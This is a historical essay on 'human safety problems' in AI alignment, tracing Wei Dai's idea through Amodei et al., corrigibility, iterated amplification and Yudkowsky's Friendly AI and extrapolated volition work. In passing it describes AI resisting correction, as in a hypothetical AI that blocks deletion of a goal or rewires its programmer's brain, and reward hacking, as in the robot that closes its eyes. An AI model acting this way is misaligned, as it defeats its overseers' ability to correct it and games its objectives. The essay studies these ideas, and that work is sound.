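# Human safety problems: the origins and reception of an idea in AI alignment

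## Machine failures, human principals and the terms of the debate

Much AI safety research concerns machines that do something their makers did not want. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on AI and philosophy, argued in 2018 that people have failings of the same kinds, and that these matter even when the machine behaves as it should. Suppose someone whose first long relationship has just ended asks an AI model to write a message to the former partner. The model writes exactly what the person asks for, with no aim of its own and no factual errors. The person, who is new to this situation, judges the message to be right, sends it, and regrets it within the hour.

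Something close to this does happen. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used a privacy-preserving tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. It found about fifty instances in which users had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached. Many of these users regretted it at once, and a recurring phrase was "I should have listened to my own intuition". Such cases are rare, and severe potential for distorting a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But among conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential drew thumbs-up ratings at a higher rate than the baseline, so approval at the time may be a poor guide to what people think later. The study does not show that the situations were new to the users,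 and Claude often supplied the whole script, so it supports the general worry more than the pure case above.

The idea is that many of the ways AI systems fail have counterparts in people, so an AI that faithfully serves a person may act on that person's failures. It may even cause them by creating situations that the person's judgement cannot handle.

A *human safety problem* is the human counterpart of a known AI safety problem. *Human safety problem*, a page on the personal research wiki Issawiki, gives much the same definition. Dai calls the wider subject *human-AI safety*, the safety of humans and AIs considered as one system.

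### Three machine failures and their proposed counterparts

The standard reference for the machine side of the comparison is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). It sets out five practical research problems about accidents, defined as unintended and harmful behaviour in machine learning systems. One of the five is *distributional shift*, in which a system learns from examples that follow one distribution, p₀, and then has to work on examples that follow another, p₁. Under the paper's definition, a system "performs reasonably" on p₁ if it often does well there and can detect when it is doing badly. A speech recogniser trained only on clean recordings tends to fail on both counts. It makes many errors on noisy speech and often remains highly confident in them, which gives nobody a reason to check.

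The same paper's section on distributional shift hints at the human counterpart. It opens with examples of people in unfamiliar situations, such as flying an aeroplane, travelling in a country with a very different culture, or taking care of children for the first time. Amodei and colleagues write that the key skill in such situations, and often a rare one, is recognising one's own ignorance. They use the comparison to introduce the machine problem, and one remedy they suggest is for a machine out of its depth to ask a human. That helps only if the human is not also out of their depth. Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, argues that distributional shift is inevitable in general settings, and that designers cannot remove the resulting uncertainty by choosing a universally correct reward function in advance. If so, neither the machine nor the human can count on facing only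 familiar situations.

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has found or built to make a system give a wrong answer. AIhub's *Unsolved ML safety problems* (2021) gives the example of an image that an attacker has changed in small, carefully chosen ways so that a neural network misreads it with high confidence. This differs from a chance error because the attacker searched for an input that would cause it. Dai proposed a human counterpart, an argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive. Someone who happens to meet a bad argument and believes it has made a familiar kind of error, but a system that tries thousands of arguments and keeps whichever one changes the person's mind is doing something much closer to what the attacker does to the network.

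In *reward hacking*, a system earns a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. Amodei and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that is rewarded for not seeing any messes and so closes its eyes. They also report a real case in which an automated design process was supposed to produce a circuit that kept time, but instead produced a radio that picked up the regular emissions of a nearby computer. Issawiki proposes drug addiction as the human version. Amodei and colleagues had made a similar point, remarking that a person would probably enjoy addictive substances once they took them but still not want to be an addict. Issawiki also lists Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target. Machine learning researchers took this law from economics, where it already described people and institutions.

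| Machine failure | Machine example | Proposed human counterpart | What the proposal still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributional shift | A robot that learned its job in a factory uses harsh cleaning materials in an office | A person meets circumstances unlike any they have learned from; more broadly, modern life differs from the conditions in which humans evolved | Evidence that moral judgement, and not only practical skill, breaks down in new circumstances |
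| Adversarial example | A network misreads a slightly altered image with high confidence | A false argument or a tempting option that a search has turned up because it works on people | Evidence that a search can find such inputs reliably, and that careful thought does not catch them |
| Reward hacking | A robot closes its eyes to avoid seeing messes | Addiction; pursuit of a measure in place of the thing it measures | An account of what plays the part, in a person, of the designer's purpose |

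These counterparts are proposals, and most of the people who make them have said so. The wiki's author introduced its list of pairs as a "speculative table, probably a dumb idea". Resemblances are easy to find, so each pairing needs its own evidence.

All of these terms are also difficult to apply to values. An engineer can check a speech recogniser's output against what the speaker actually said, but there is no agreed standard for what a person ought to value. The usual response is to define *value corruption* as a change in values that the person would reject on careful reflection (*value drift* is a looser term for any gradual change, welcome or unwelcome). But this definition relies on the person's own reflection, which may itself fail.

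### Principals, and what the term leaves out

A *principal* is the person or group an AI is meant to serve. The word comes from economics, where a principal engages an agent to act on their behalf. Other writers say operator, user or overseer, and the choice of word can hide a difference, because the company that builds a system and the customer who uses it may want different things. Two DeepMind papers show this difference. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), by Jan Leike and others, defines the alignment problem by the user's intentions, while *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Shah, Irpan and colleagues, defines misalignment by the developer's intentions.

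Shah and colleagues' 2025 paper sorts severe risks partly by who has bad intent, which helps distinguish human safety problems from related risks. In *misuse*, a user deliberately instructs the AI to cause harm against the developer's wishes, as when a hacker gets help with an attack on critical infrastructure. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that AI which is aligned with human goals and as capable as people across the board would carry a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse. Like Dai, they think an aligned AI can still do great harm in human hands. In a human safety problem, though, the principal need not mean any harm, and this changes which defences help. Developers can restrict dangerous capabilities to vetted users and monitor for threatening behaviour, but a well-meaning person whose judgement is about to fail would pass the vetting.

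In an ordinary mistake, a person's judgement works but lacks a fact. Someone who asks an AI to book a train for the wrong day because they misread a calendar will correct the request when they see the right date. In a human safety problem, the person may have all the facts and still endorse the wrong choice, because they are in a situation where their judgement is no longer reliable. The difference is a matter of degree, and a frightened first-time parent could be in either position. Shah and colleagues use "mistakes" in another sense, for cases where an AI causes harm without knowing that it will.

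Two people with good judgement may also want incompatible things. A landlord and a tenant, each with a capable AI, have a conflict of interest that better judgement on both sides need not remove. Issawiki pairs machine misalignment with the principal-agent problem, in which an employee's interests diverge from an employer's. That problem concerns a relation between people, so it fits awkwardly with a definition about failures within a person. Shah and colleagues classify many harms from interaction among several parties as *structural risks*, which no single person or developer could have prevented by acting differently.

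None of their four areas quite covers a well-meaning principal with failing judgement. They say that the areas overlap and are not exhaustive. Dai has used "human safety problems" more broadly than the definition here, and would include everyday carelessness and malice. The narrower sense is easier to test because it leaves out harms that people already recognise under other names.

### Corrigibility and iterated amplification

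*Corrigibility* is an AI's disposition to accept correction and to help its principal stay in control. Early uses of the word described a system that would not resist its operators' attempts to modify it or shut it down. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who was at OpenAI in 2018, used it more broadly, to include helping the principal to clarify their preferences and make better decisions. Corrigibility is attractive because designers expect to make mistakes, and a corrigible system lets the principal correct them. Since the principal does the correcting, it offers less protection when the principal is the one in error.

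*Iterated amplification* is Christiano's scheme for training stronger AI by repeatedly combining a human's judgement with help from weaker AI. He described its structure in a comment on *New safety research agenda*, a 2018 post by DeepMind's Victoria Krakovna, who posts as Vika. An amplification step makes an agent more capable, usually by splitting a task into pieces and having the agent solve each piece. A distillation step then uses the resulting slow but strong expert to train a new, efficient agent, which the next round amplifies. The hope is that each step preserves alignment, as long as the expert is "smart enough" relative to the agent it trains.

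The reasoning resembles a proof by induction, with a safe starting point and an argument that every round preserves safety. Dai made this form explicit in *A general model of safety-oriented AI development*, which describes a team of humans and AIs that adds a new AI in each round while maintaining a chosen set of safety properties. One commenter objected that any such property of the team would be "soft" and would tend to drift over many rounds, and Dai agreed. If the first member of the team is a human, the induction also works only if that human is safe. Christiano did not think the process had to start with a human, and thought it reasonably likely that it would start from a simple core of corrigible reasoning instead.

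### The people and the forums

In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that worked on the theory of safe advanced AI. This history begins with his early writing on Friendly AI, meaning AI that reliably benefits people. In 2009 he started LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI. The Alignment Forum, a companion site for technical work on alignment, opened in 2018, and its posts also appear on LessWrong.

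Dai took part in these discussions as an independent writer, already known among cryptographers for b-money, a 1998 proposal for electronic cash that the Bitcoin paper cites. The other three worked on machine learning. Christiano finished a doctorate in learning theory in 2017, then ran OpenAI's language model alignment team before moving to the Alignment Research Center (Filan, 2021). He is best known in this debate for *intent alignment*, the view that an AI is aligned if it is trying to do what its principal wants. Rohin Shah was a doctoral student at Berkeley in 2018, wrote a newsletter summarising alignment research, and later joined DeepMind. Leike led the work on DeepMind's 2018 agenda and later worked at OpenAI and Anthropic.

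Much of these people's discussion of human safety problems is in comment threads. LessWrong's index page *Human-AI Safety*, which Dai has edited, lists the two central posts of December 2018 as two-minute reads with 38 and 25 comments. The most direct exchange with DeepMind is under Vika's post, where Dai asked whether it was safe to assume a safe user, and Leike replied that the problem was obviously important but outside the scope of the paper.

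Threads like these are useful to a historian because they are dated and because people concede points in them that they might leave out of a paper. But a comment may be a first reaction, and its author may drop the view a week later. Silence is even harder to interpret. Dai took the lack of replies from some researchers as a sign of neglect, while Shah said that he generally took silence under a post as weak evidence of agreement. The subject has also remained closely tied to Dai. The AI Alignment Forum's equivalent index page, *Human-AI Safety*, is a stub, and the four posts at the top are all by Dai. Volunteers maintain such pages, so the page is a poor guide to how many researchers have worked on the same questions under other headings.

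The main dates are these:

- **2001 and 2004:** Yudkowsky considers how a Friendly AI could survive its programmers' errors, and then proposes *coherent extrapolated volition*, in which AI acts on what humanity would want with more knowledge, thought and growth.
- **2016:** Amodei and colleagues publish their list of accident problems, and compare distributional shift with a person's first attempt at an unfamiliar task.
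- **April to June 2018:** Christiano publishes the intent-based definition of alignment, and Dai describes AI development as a team effort that must stay safe from round to round.
- **November 2018:** DeepMind's safety team announces its reward modelling agenda, and Dai asks about unsafe users.
- **13 and 16 December 2018:** Dai posts "Three AI Safety Related Ideas" and "Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety".
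- **2025 and 2026:** Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe *gradual disempowerment*, the loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government, and Sharma and colleagues look for related effects in individual conversations.

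## Programmers' errors in Friendly AI and extrapolated volition, 2001 to 2004

The earliest work in this history is about errors made by the programmers of a powerful AI. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) assumed that such an AI might rewrite its own code and quickly become far more capable than its makers, so that a mistake in its goals could become permanent. He wanted a design that would correct its programmers' errors, including ones they did not know they had made. In his account, a "truly perfect" Friendly AI would do the right thing even if all its programmers were wrong about what that was.

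### Programmers' statements as evidence

An AI that takes its goals to be correct by definition has a reason to resist correction. Suppose it has three final goals and a programmer tries to delete one. The AI predicts that its future self will pursue all three goals if it blocks the change and only two if it doesn't, so blocking the change is better by its current goals. Telling the AI to aim for whatever satisfies the programmer fails in another way. In a dialogue Yudkowsky wrote to show this, the AI works out that the programmer would be even more satisfied with a rewired brain, and sets out to rewire it.

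His answer was *external reference semantics*, in which the AI treats "Friendliness" as the name of something outside itself and holds hypotheses about what that thing is. He compared this with two simpler designs. In the first, the AI aims to satisfy whatever its concept of Friendliness contains, so it can succeed by swapping the contents for something easier. In the second, the AI aims at a fixed description, which removes that shortcut but leads it to defend the description against its own programmers. An AI with external reference semantics gains nothing by swapping or freezing its description, because the description is only an approximation to something external.

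What the programmers type is then evidence, because the AI believes that they know something about Friendliness. Yudkowsky gave a worked example with 100,000 possible worlds, which differ in whether some action X is Friendly and in what the programmer says about it:

| | Programmer says "Friendly" | Programmer says "unFriendly" | Programmer says nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X is Friendly | 72,000 | 9 | 17,991 | 90,000 |
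| X is unFriendly | 100 | 9,000 | 900 | 10,000 |

Before the programmer says anything, the probability that X is Friendly is 90%. If the AI hears "Friendly", that probability rises to 72,000/72,100, or 99.86%. If it hears "unFriendly", the probability that X is unFriendly rises from 10% to 9,000/9,009, or 99.90%. If the programmer says nothing, the probability that X is Friendly rises to 95.24%, because programmers are more likely to speak up about something bad than about something good.

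One sentence from a programmer therefore almost settles the matter, but only if the programmer is reliable. If the programmer wrongly approved half of the unFriendly cases, instead of one in a hundred, hearing "Friendly" would raise the probability only to 93.5%. People probably make more of these errors in situations that are new to them, so an AI that applied error rates from familiar cases to new ones would be overconfident in its programmers' answers.

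Uncertainty also gives the AI a reason to keep listening to its programmers. If a plan has a 90% chance of fitting the current description of Friendliness, and the description has a 90% chance of being right, the plan has an 81% chance of being Friendly. An AI that cut itself off from its programmers would lose its best way to find out what the description missed.

A young AI's trust in its programmers is circular, because it learns from them that they are reliable. Yudkowsky accepted this but pointed out that it limits trust, because an untrustworthy programmer would also claim to be trustworthy. If an AI reads about human nature and decides there is a 0.2% chance that self-serving bias has distorted everything its programmers say, nothing they tell it can raise its confidence in their statements above 99.8%. He thought honest mistakes would do limited damage, because someone who is wrong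 about one subject may still have taught the AI sound methods for finding errors. Deliberate lies would be worse, because a liar has a motive to corrupt those methods too.

### Shapers, anchors and causal validity

External reference semantics does not explain where the programmers get their knowledge of Friendliness. *Shaper semantics* (in full, shaper/anchor semantics) addresses this question through the causes of people's moral beliefs. A *shaper* is anything that produces or modifies moral conclusions, whether a principle, such as the equal worth of persons, or something less conscious, such as the expectation that there must be a reason for treating two people differently. Yudkowsky's example is a proposal that an AI should give half weight to the wishes of people with a certain letter in their surnames. Most people would reject this at once because they see no reason why the letter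 should matter. If an AI learns the cause of this verdict as well as the verdict itself, it can go beyond the case of surnames and reject arbitrary distinctions that nobody has mentioned to it.

Programmers cannot always say why they believe something, so the design also has *anchors*. An anchor marks a belief whose causes are not fully known, and the AI looks for those causes by asking questions or by reasoning about how people think. If a programmer defends a sound prohibition with a bad argument, the AI does not drop the prohibition as soon as the argument fails, but considers that there may be a good reason that nobody has stated.

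*Causal validity semantics* extends this treatment to the AI's own construction. The AI regards its goals, its code and even its way of representing goals as effects of what its programmers were trying to do, and it corrects them where something has interfered. Yudkowsky compared a bug or a badly designed goal system to a typing error. Someone who means to type "friendly" and sees "frqendly" on the screen deletes the q because they didn't mean to type it.

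The rule behind this is that an effect cannot be more valid than its causes. He acknowledged that the rule has a serious flaw. Every chain of causes leads back to a time before anything had purposes, so applying the rule strictly would invalidate every goal, along with the reason for applying the rule. His provisional answer was that the AI should use its principles as a whole to judge each part of them and repair the errors it can identify, much as human philosophers do. He called this conclusion very tentative and said he would not be surprised if it needed correction.

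### One mistaken belief, step by step

An example in the same work is set on an imaginary planet, where the Dexters want cars to drive on the right and the Sinisters want them on the left. Both treat this as a moral question, although both ultimately want fewer accidents. Suppose a Sinister programmer tells an AI that Friendly traffic control sends cars to the left, but driving on the right is in fact safer on this planet.

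With external reference semantics alone, the AI becomes almost certain that the left is Friendly. It will change its mind if the programmer does, because it has learned that later statements usually correct earlier ones, but it is unlikely to find the error by itself.

With shaper semantics, the AI looks for the reasons behind the statement and finds a wish to prevent accidents and a belief that driving on the left prevents them. Accident records contradict the belief. The AI keeps the wish, replaces the belief and concludes that cars should drive on the right. It would then check this with the programmer, because Yudkowsky expected a young AI to confirm its guesses about what people meant before acting on them.

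Party loyalty may also have led the programmer to build the system so that it never compares stated reasons with accident records. Under causal validity semantics, the AI would treat this omission as a product of bias that conflicts with the aim of building a safe traffic controller, and would repair it. It could do so only if enough of the system worked for it to notice the omission, and Yudkowsky said that the AI needs some correct moral content to start from.

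In June 2002, he wrote to the SL4 mailing list, in *Re: QUES: CFAI +*, that an example of causal validity semantics in use was "probably long overdue" and should almost certainly have been in the original.

Factual errors are easy to find because the AI can check them against records. But if a programmer does not care what happens to pedestrians, the AI can find that fault only if it conflicts with something else the AI has learned. To correct faults peculiar to one programmer, Yudkowsky proposed grounding the AI's morality in traits that nearly all people share. He thought that across all of humanity, selfishness would mostly cancel out because each person favours someone different, while altruism would accumulate. This would not remove a fault that almost everyone shares, such as indifference to the suffering of animals, if that is a moral error.

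### Extrapolated volition

By 2004 Yudkowsky had changed his account of what the AI should aim at. He first called the new aim "Collective Volition". In the announcement, *Update to Friendly AI theory* (2004), he joked that if he heard no objections before the Singularity, he would assume the whole human species was happy with the plan.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) introduced the central idea with an example of two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there, but it is in box B. Fred's *decision* is box A, but his *volition* is box B, because he would ask for box B if he knew what was in it.

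In a harder case, a genie warns Fred that his wish is dangerous, Fred tells it to stop talking back and follow orders, and it obeys. Yudkowsky did not think giving Fred such a genie would help him, and saw little moral difference between murder by genie and murder by bullet. The 2004 essay therefore already describes a servant that does harm by obeying a person whose judgement has failed, and Yudkowsky's remedy was to change what the servant aims at.

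*Coherent extrapolated volition*, as Yudkowsky defined it, is what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. The diamond example illustrates knowing more. Thinking faster includes thinking better, as when a week's reflection would show you a simpler way to get what you want. To explain the third condition, Yudkowsky imagined that Fred decides to kill a man called Steve because he hates him, then makes up the reason that Steve must be stopped from hurting others. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and a Fred who hated less would be horrified by the plan, so killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition. The fourth condition is there because people form their values in company, which an extrapolation of someone reasoning alone in a padded cell would miss.

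The AI would act only where many people's extrapolated wishes agree. Agreement is not a simple head count, since a strong and clear preference held by 10% of people might offset a weak and confused one held by 60%. Yudkowsky used three terms for what can weaken the result:

- **Spread** is unpredictability. Whether you will want a banana tomorrow may depend on things that nobody can calculate.
- **Muddle** is self-contradiction. You would refuse the banana if you got it, and complain if you did not.
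- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the result to you as you are now. At short distance you would readily agree, at medium distance you would need long education and argument, and at long distance you would find the result incomprehensible.

Spread and distance should weaken a positive instruction more than a warning. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our remote future selves will place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive can follow. In Yudkowsky's view, that chance would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. If humanity's wishes turned out to be too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt should fail visibly and safely.

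He intended the whole procedure as an *initial dynamic*, a starting process that finds out which process people would want and can then replace itself with that one.

### Why the programmers should not write in their own morality

Yudkowsky complained that other people's proposals for AI morality consisted of a few principles, and that nobody proposing them had asked what would happen if the principles were wrong. They could easily be wrong, since slavery once seemed normal and harmless to many people, and some present practices may look as bad to our descendants. An AI that locked in its programmers' morality would keep acting on such mistakes even after people discovered them.

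The principles would also be incomplete. He pictured human psychology, very roughly, as a sum of drives U₁(x), U₂(x) and so on, up to perhaps U₂₄₅(x). Ten commandments might give the AI rough copies of the first ten. The AI would then disregard the others, and might protect people from harm while sacrificing their liberty. Commandments also rely on the listener having a human mind. A human student interprets "do not harm people" using emotions that the AI may not have.

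The remaining reasons concern fairness and conflict. Programmers have done nothing to earn a larger vote than anyone else. If whoever builds the AI gets to choose its morality, people with different moralities have a reason to fight over who builds it. Yudkowsky asked what advice he would give to al-Qaeda programmers who were writing a superintelligence and honestly feared getting it wrong. Neither side would accept advice to adopt the other's values. He thought each could accept the other's advice not to trust one's present self, to extrapolate, and to include the whole world. Such advice works only between people who already suspect they are mistaken, and he set aside those who simply want to rule.

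One correspondent was uneasy that the procedure put even basic rights to a vote. Yudkowsky replied that if he wrote down ten inalienable rights himself, he would get at least three of them wrong. He conceded that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision," and that the programmers' starting definition of volition might affect which stable outcome was reached.

### The Last Judge

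Because the procedure might work as designed and still do harm, Yudkowsky considered appointing a *Last Judge*, an unusually tolerant person who would look at the predicted outcome before the AI acted on it and either approve or veto it. The judge could not otherwise steer the AI, because that would amount to taking over the world.

Yudkowsky saw a serious difficulty with relying on a Last Judge. A good future will contain things that horrify people today, so a judge's horror is poor evidence that something has gone wrong. An American from 1800 would have found much of the America of 2000 shocking, and even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. Yudkowsky did not expect that he himself would get ten out of ten questions right if they were the kind a judge might face. The last check on the system would thus be a person in a very unfamiliar situation, where distributional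 shift makes judgement least reliable. His general rule was to trust nothing until you can see that it works better than you do. He left open whether a Last Judge would be needed, and hoped that a better theory would specify how to verify the AI.

### What is wrong with people, and what he still trusted

In 2001 Yudkowsky saw rationalisation as the main human fault. He argued that evolution gave people sincere moral ideals, but also a habit of inventing justifications for acting selfishly. An AI without that habit could take the ideals at face value. He thought that even a human could overcome the problem almost completely if they knew evolutionary psychology and already believed that altruism is good and rationalisation bad. He returned to the unreliability of evolved minds in essays from 2007 to 2009.

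The later essay lists more faults. People are ignorant and reason badly, they act from hatreds they would disown, and whole societies are morally immature. Yudkowsky considered the possibility that only 20% of people are nice in the relevant sense. The other 80%, once extrapolated, might vote to exclude the 20% or to make sure the 20% also grew up selfish. He called this "a real possibility" but declined to design the procedure to rule it out, because a programmer who adjusts the procedure until it gives the right answer is dictating morality again.

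He still trusted people's wish to be better. Anyone who imagines a bad future and recoils from it is applying a standard, and that standard exists in a human mind, where an AI could find it. This shows only that some people have the standard, not that most do or that extrapolation would strengthen it. He based his impression that most people want to be better on intuition, which he labelled "worthless reasoning".

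### Harm to people's values after the AI is running

Both works attribute the danger mainly to what programmers write into the AI. In the 2004 essay, disasters come from giving the AI a bad target. For example, an AI trained to make humans smile covers the solar system in tiny smiley faces. When an AI tampers with people's minds, the cause is usually the same. In the 2001 work, the AI rewires the programmer's brain because its goal is the programmer's satisfaction, and Yudkowsky warned that an AI might even manipulate humanity's moral beliefs if its designers made a mistake in linking its goal to those beliefs. In *Re: Collective Volition*, a June 2004 message to the same mailing list, he explained that an AI built to satisfy human utility functions (numerical measures of what people want) would alter humans to make them easy to satisfy. He again proposed changing the target, so that the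 AI would treat its decisions as an approximation to what extrapolated humanity would *decide*, instead of trying to give people whatever they happen to want.

Yudkowsky went further when asked what should happen if someone disagrees with the AI's conclusions. He guessed that the AI arguing with humanity, or even displaying its reasoning, "would hurt us". He thought people ought to work out their own philosophies, and that if they came to rely on asking their extrapolated selves, those selves could only report that they too would ask. Here people are worse off for listening to the AI even though it has the right target and tells the truth. But he gave the idea only a few sentences, and his solution was for the AI to keep quiet and help. He did not consider how an AI that people do talk to, and that does what they ask, might gradually change what they value.

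### Whether extrapolation itself can go wrong

If people's judgement is faulty, a procedure that extends it may extend the faults. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, raised an early version of this problem in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005). He welcomed the new theory for no longer relying on undefined words such as "valid" and "mistaken", which had been central in 2001. But he objected that a prediction is a spread of possible futures, and that there may be no single volition that holds across all of them. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, an AI that found no coherent wish would stop. Hibbard replied in effect that stopping one AI would not prevent other groups from building theirs. He also preferred continuing interaction between people and the AI to the computation of a "final" volition. This last objection fits less well, because Yudkowsky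 had presented the first extrapolation as a starting point.

A more basic disagreement is whether extrapolation brings people closer to agreement. Yudkowsky expected it to, because many conflicts rest on factual mistakes, poor reasoning or impulses that people would rather not have. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation* argued that agreement becomes harder the further one extrapolates, because people differ more in who they wish they were than in their everyday wants. The commenter suggested finding humanity's common wishes first and extrapolating afterwards. Yudkowsky's view seems right for disputes like the one over driving on the left, but it is much less clear that it holds for disputes over abortion or the role of the state, and nobody has been able to test it.

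The result of extrapolation may also depend on its route, since someone who hears a set of arguments in one order may settle on different values from someone who hears them in another. Marcello, a LessWrong contributor, made an objection of this kind, and Dai added his own comments. One possible reply is that people who learned about such effects would dislike them and keep reflecting until their values no longer depended on the order. That might happen, but people can know that the order matters without knowing which order is better, and two people could each reach stable values that the other would reject.

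Dai's alternative was to specify volition "manually", before building the AI. It comes up in *Criticisms of CEV request for links*, a LessWrong thread that began more than six years after the essay, when someone asked where to find his criticisms. People could examine the specification before anything depended on it, rather than rely on an extrapolation that nobody could inspect. This approach would also make fallible people responsible again for getting a very hard piece of philosophy right.

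Others in that thread doubted that an AI could know which direction to extrapolate in. One commenter argued that your idea of wisdom reflects your present limitations, so "what would I do if I were wiser?" may have no clear meaning. Another pointed out that one person would send you to LessWrong to become wiser and another would send you to church. Yudkowsky had considered this problem in 2004 and proposed that the AI first ask how you would define wisdom if you knew more and thought faster, then ask the resulting, slightly wiser self for a better definition, and so on, keeping track of the growing distance from your present self. The process therefore has a definite starting point in the actual person. But each step relies on the judgement that the previous step produced, so an early mistake could persist to the end without any later self recognising it. A later LessWrong essay, *Coherent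 extrapolated dreaming*, argues that the proposal lacks a theory of what in a person can become wise, and later schemes that consult an idealised human need such a theory too.

*Iterated Collective Volition Extrapolation*, a 2005 proposal on the SL4 list, would have let living people judge each round of extrapolation. This would catch results that people today find plainly wrong, but it would also restrict the extrapolation to the limits of their judgement, which it was supposed to overcome.

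Yudkowsky wrote that if more than one endpoint was stable and each was best by its own standard, that was acceptable "as long as we end up in a Nice Place to Live". Someone, or some process, still has to judge whether an endpoint is a nice place to live. An extrapolation that had drifted badly would presumably approve of its own endpoint, so that judgement would fall to the Last Judge, or to whatever form of verification a later theory might supply.

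### How he later regarded both works

Within three years Yudkowsky thought that his younger self had failed to get the theory right, "not even close", although he could see the foundations of extrapolated volition in it. He also wrote in the new essay that it was already obsolete. Two days after writing it, he had decided that he had confused a procedure for asking what people want with a description of a pleasant world to live in, and he moved his rules about agreement and influence from the procedure to the description. Readers have sometimes taken his remark about obsolescence as a verdict on the whole proposal, but it referred to this narrower change. He did add that he might abandon the entire idea in 2005.

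In *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a page last updated in August 2023, Yudkowsky still describes the idea as something you would do with an extremely advanced AI "if you're extremely confident of your ability to align it on complicated targets." In 2004 he said it was what he would do if he solved the technical problems, and warned even then that those problems were the harder part.

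## Humans described as unreliable machines, 2007 to 2017

In 2001 Yudkowsky had asked how an AI could learn from programmers who make mistakes. From 2007 he wrote mostly about people, in essays on human reasoning that later became the core of LessWrong. He often described the human mind in terms that engineers use for machines, and other LessWrong writers did the same over the next ten years. These writers sometimes argued that a person and an AI can fail in the same way, but quite often they used AI as an example of a mind without the human fault.

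### Superstimuli

A superstimulus triggers an evolved response more strongly than anything in the environment where the response evolved. Yudkowsky's main example in *Superstimuli and the Collapse of Western Civilization* (2007) was a candy bar, which has more concentrated sugar, salt and fat than any food hunter-gatherers could find. For them, tastiness was a fairly reliable sign of healthy food, but it fails as a sign for the candy bar because the candy bar's taste "wasn't in the training dataset".

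That phrase comes from machine learning, and the example fits distributional shift well. Yudkowsky added that companies search for products of this kind. He guessed that making a video game 5% more addictive might win a firm half of a competitor's customers, so firms have a reason to keep making games more addictive well after players start to suffer. At least three people had already died after playing online games for days without rest. A market that tries many products and keeps the most tempting ones works somewhat like an attacker looking for an adversarial example, even if nobody in it intends harm.

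People can refuse, but Yudkowsky thought that human willpower had evolved to resist weaker temptations. One commenter answered that people who know their weaknesses can plan around them, for example by working somewhere without a candy machine, and that this is good enough unless people underestimate the problem. Another had never bought World of Warcraft for fear of becoming addicted. Such planning works when people can still see that the temptation is bad for them, but it would not help someone whose idea of what is good had changed, a case the essay does not discuss. The essay's argument does not involve AI. Artificial beings appear only at the end, when it mentions a novel in which people stop having real children because artificial ones are cuter and more fun to raise.

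### Why power corrupts

In October 2008 Yudkowsky gave an evolutionary explanation of why power corrupts. He imagined a young revolutionary who honestly believes that the tribe's leaders are corrupt and that he would rule for everyone's good. Once he has power he enjoys it, holds on to it and favours his own family, though he never planned to and may still believe that he is serving the tribe. His ancestors behaved the same way and left more children, so he inherited both the sincere ideals and a response to power that he does not know he has. The sincerity is useful because people are not very good liars.

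Yudkowsky allowed that readers might call this a just-so story. He also raised an important objection himself, that hunter-gatherer bands seem to have been fairly egalitarian, so his story of chiefs and revolutions needs changing to fit them. A commenter added that some revolutionaries may have had harmful ideals from the start. Yudkowsky's direct evidence was an experience of his own. While writing about a journalist who had treated him unfairly, he realised that he could make the journalist look bad and nobody would stop him, and he felt a rush of pleasure that took a few minutes to fade. The experience suggests that the temptation exists, but it cannot show where the temptation came from.

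### Rules for corrupted hardware

The next day's essay, *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), concluded that if people evolved to believe they are acting for the group when they are really helping themselves, their sense that an act is right is poor evidence that it is. Yudkowsky called this running on "corrupted hardware". The original post opens with a similar remark by Justin Corwin about "hostile hardware".

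It follows that people should not cheat to seize power for the good of the tribe, even when doing so would be good for the tribe. The reason is that the brain that judges whether seizing power would do more good than harm is biased on that question, so people who conclude that it would do not know it. The rule sounds absurd because an ordinary decision-maker who did know it would have no reason to refuse.

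Suppose 1,000 people consider seizing power for the good of their group, and it would really help in only 10 cases. People recognise 9 of those 10, but self-interest makes the idea look good in 200 of the other cases. Of the 209 people who conclude that they should act, 9 are right, or about 4%. A rule against seizing power would prevent 200 bad outcomes and 9 good ones. If everyone thought again and caught four-fifths of the mistakes, 49 people would still want to act, and only 9 of them, or 18%, would be right. A second look would probably catch fewer mistakes than that, because the same biased brain carries it out.

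This is also why Yudkowsky did not want the rule to say "even when it *seems* to help". People would reply that in their case it really does help, because they can't see this kind of bias in themselves and take its results for plain facts about the world.

The argument depends on how often people are wrong. If seizing power usually helped, or if the bias were slight, the rule would do more harm than good. Yudkowsky appealed to historical experience but gave no figures. A commenter doubted that the limits a person needs because of faulty judgement would exactly match existing laws and customs.

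Philosophers sometimes ask whether you should push one innocent person in front of a train to save five others, and stipulate that pushing will certainly work. Yudkowsky suggested answering that a human running on corrupted hardware can never have that certainty. He then admitted that this was a dodge, since people do sometimes have to face such choices. Every legal system, for example, accepts that it will imprison some innocent people in order to catch the guilty.

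His rules are for people, and he did not think a well-designed AI would need them. He wrote that the tendency to be corrupted by power is a specific biological adaptation, and that it would no more appear in a Friendly AI than its transistors would start to bleed. He also imagined minds with the opposite fault, which overestimate the harm they do to others when they help themselves. Without a rule telling them to help themselves anyway, they would refuse to breathe for fear of using up someone else's oxygen.

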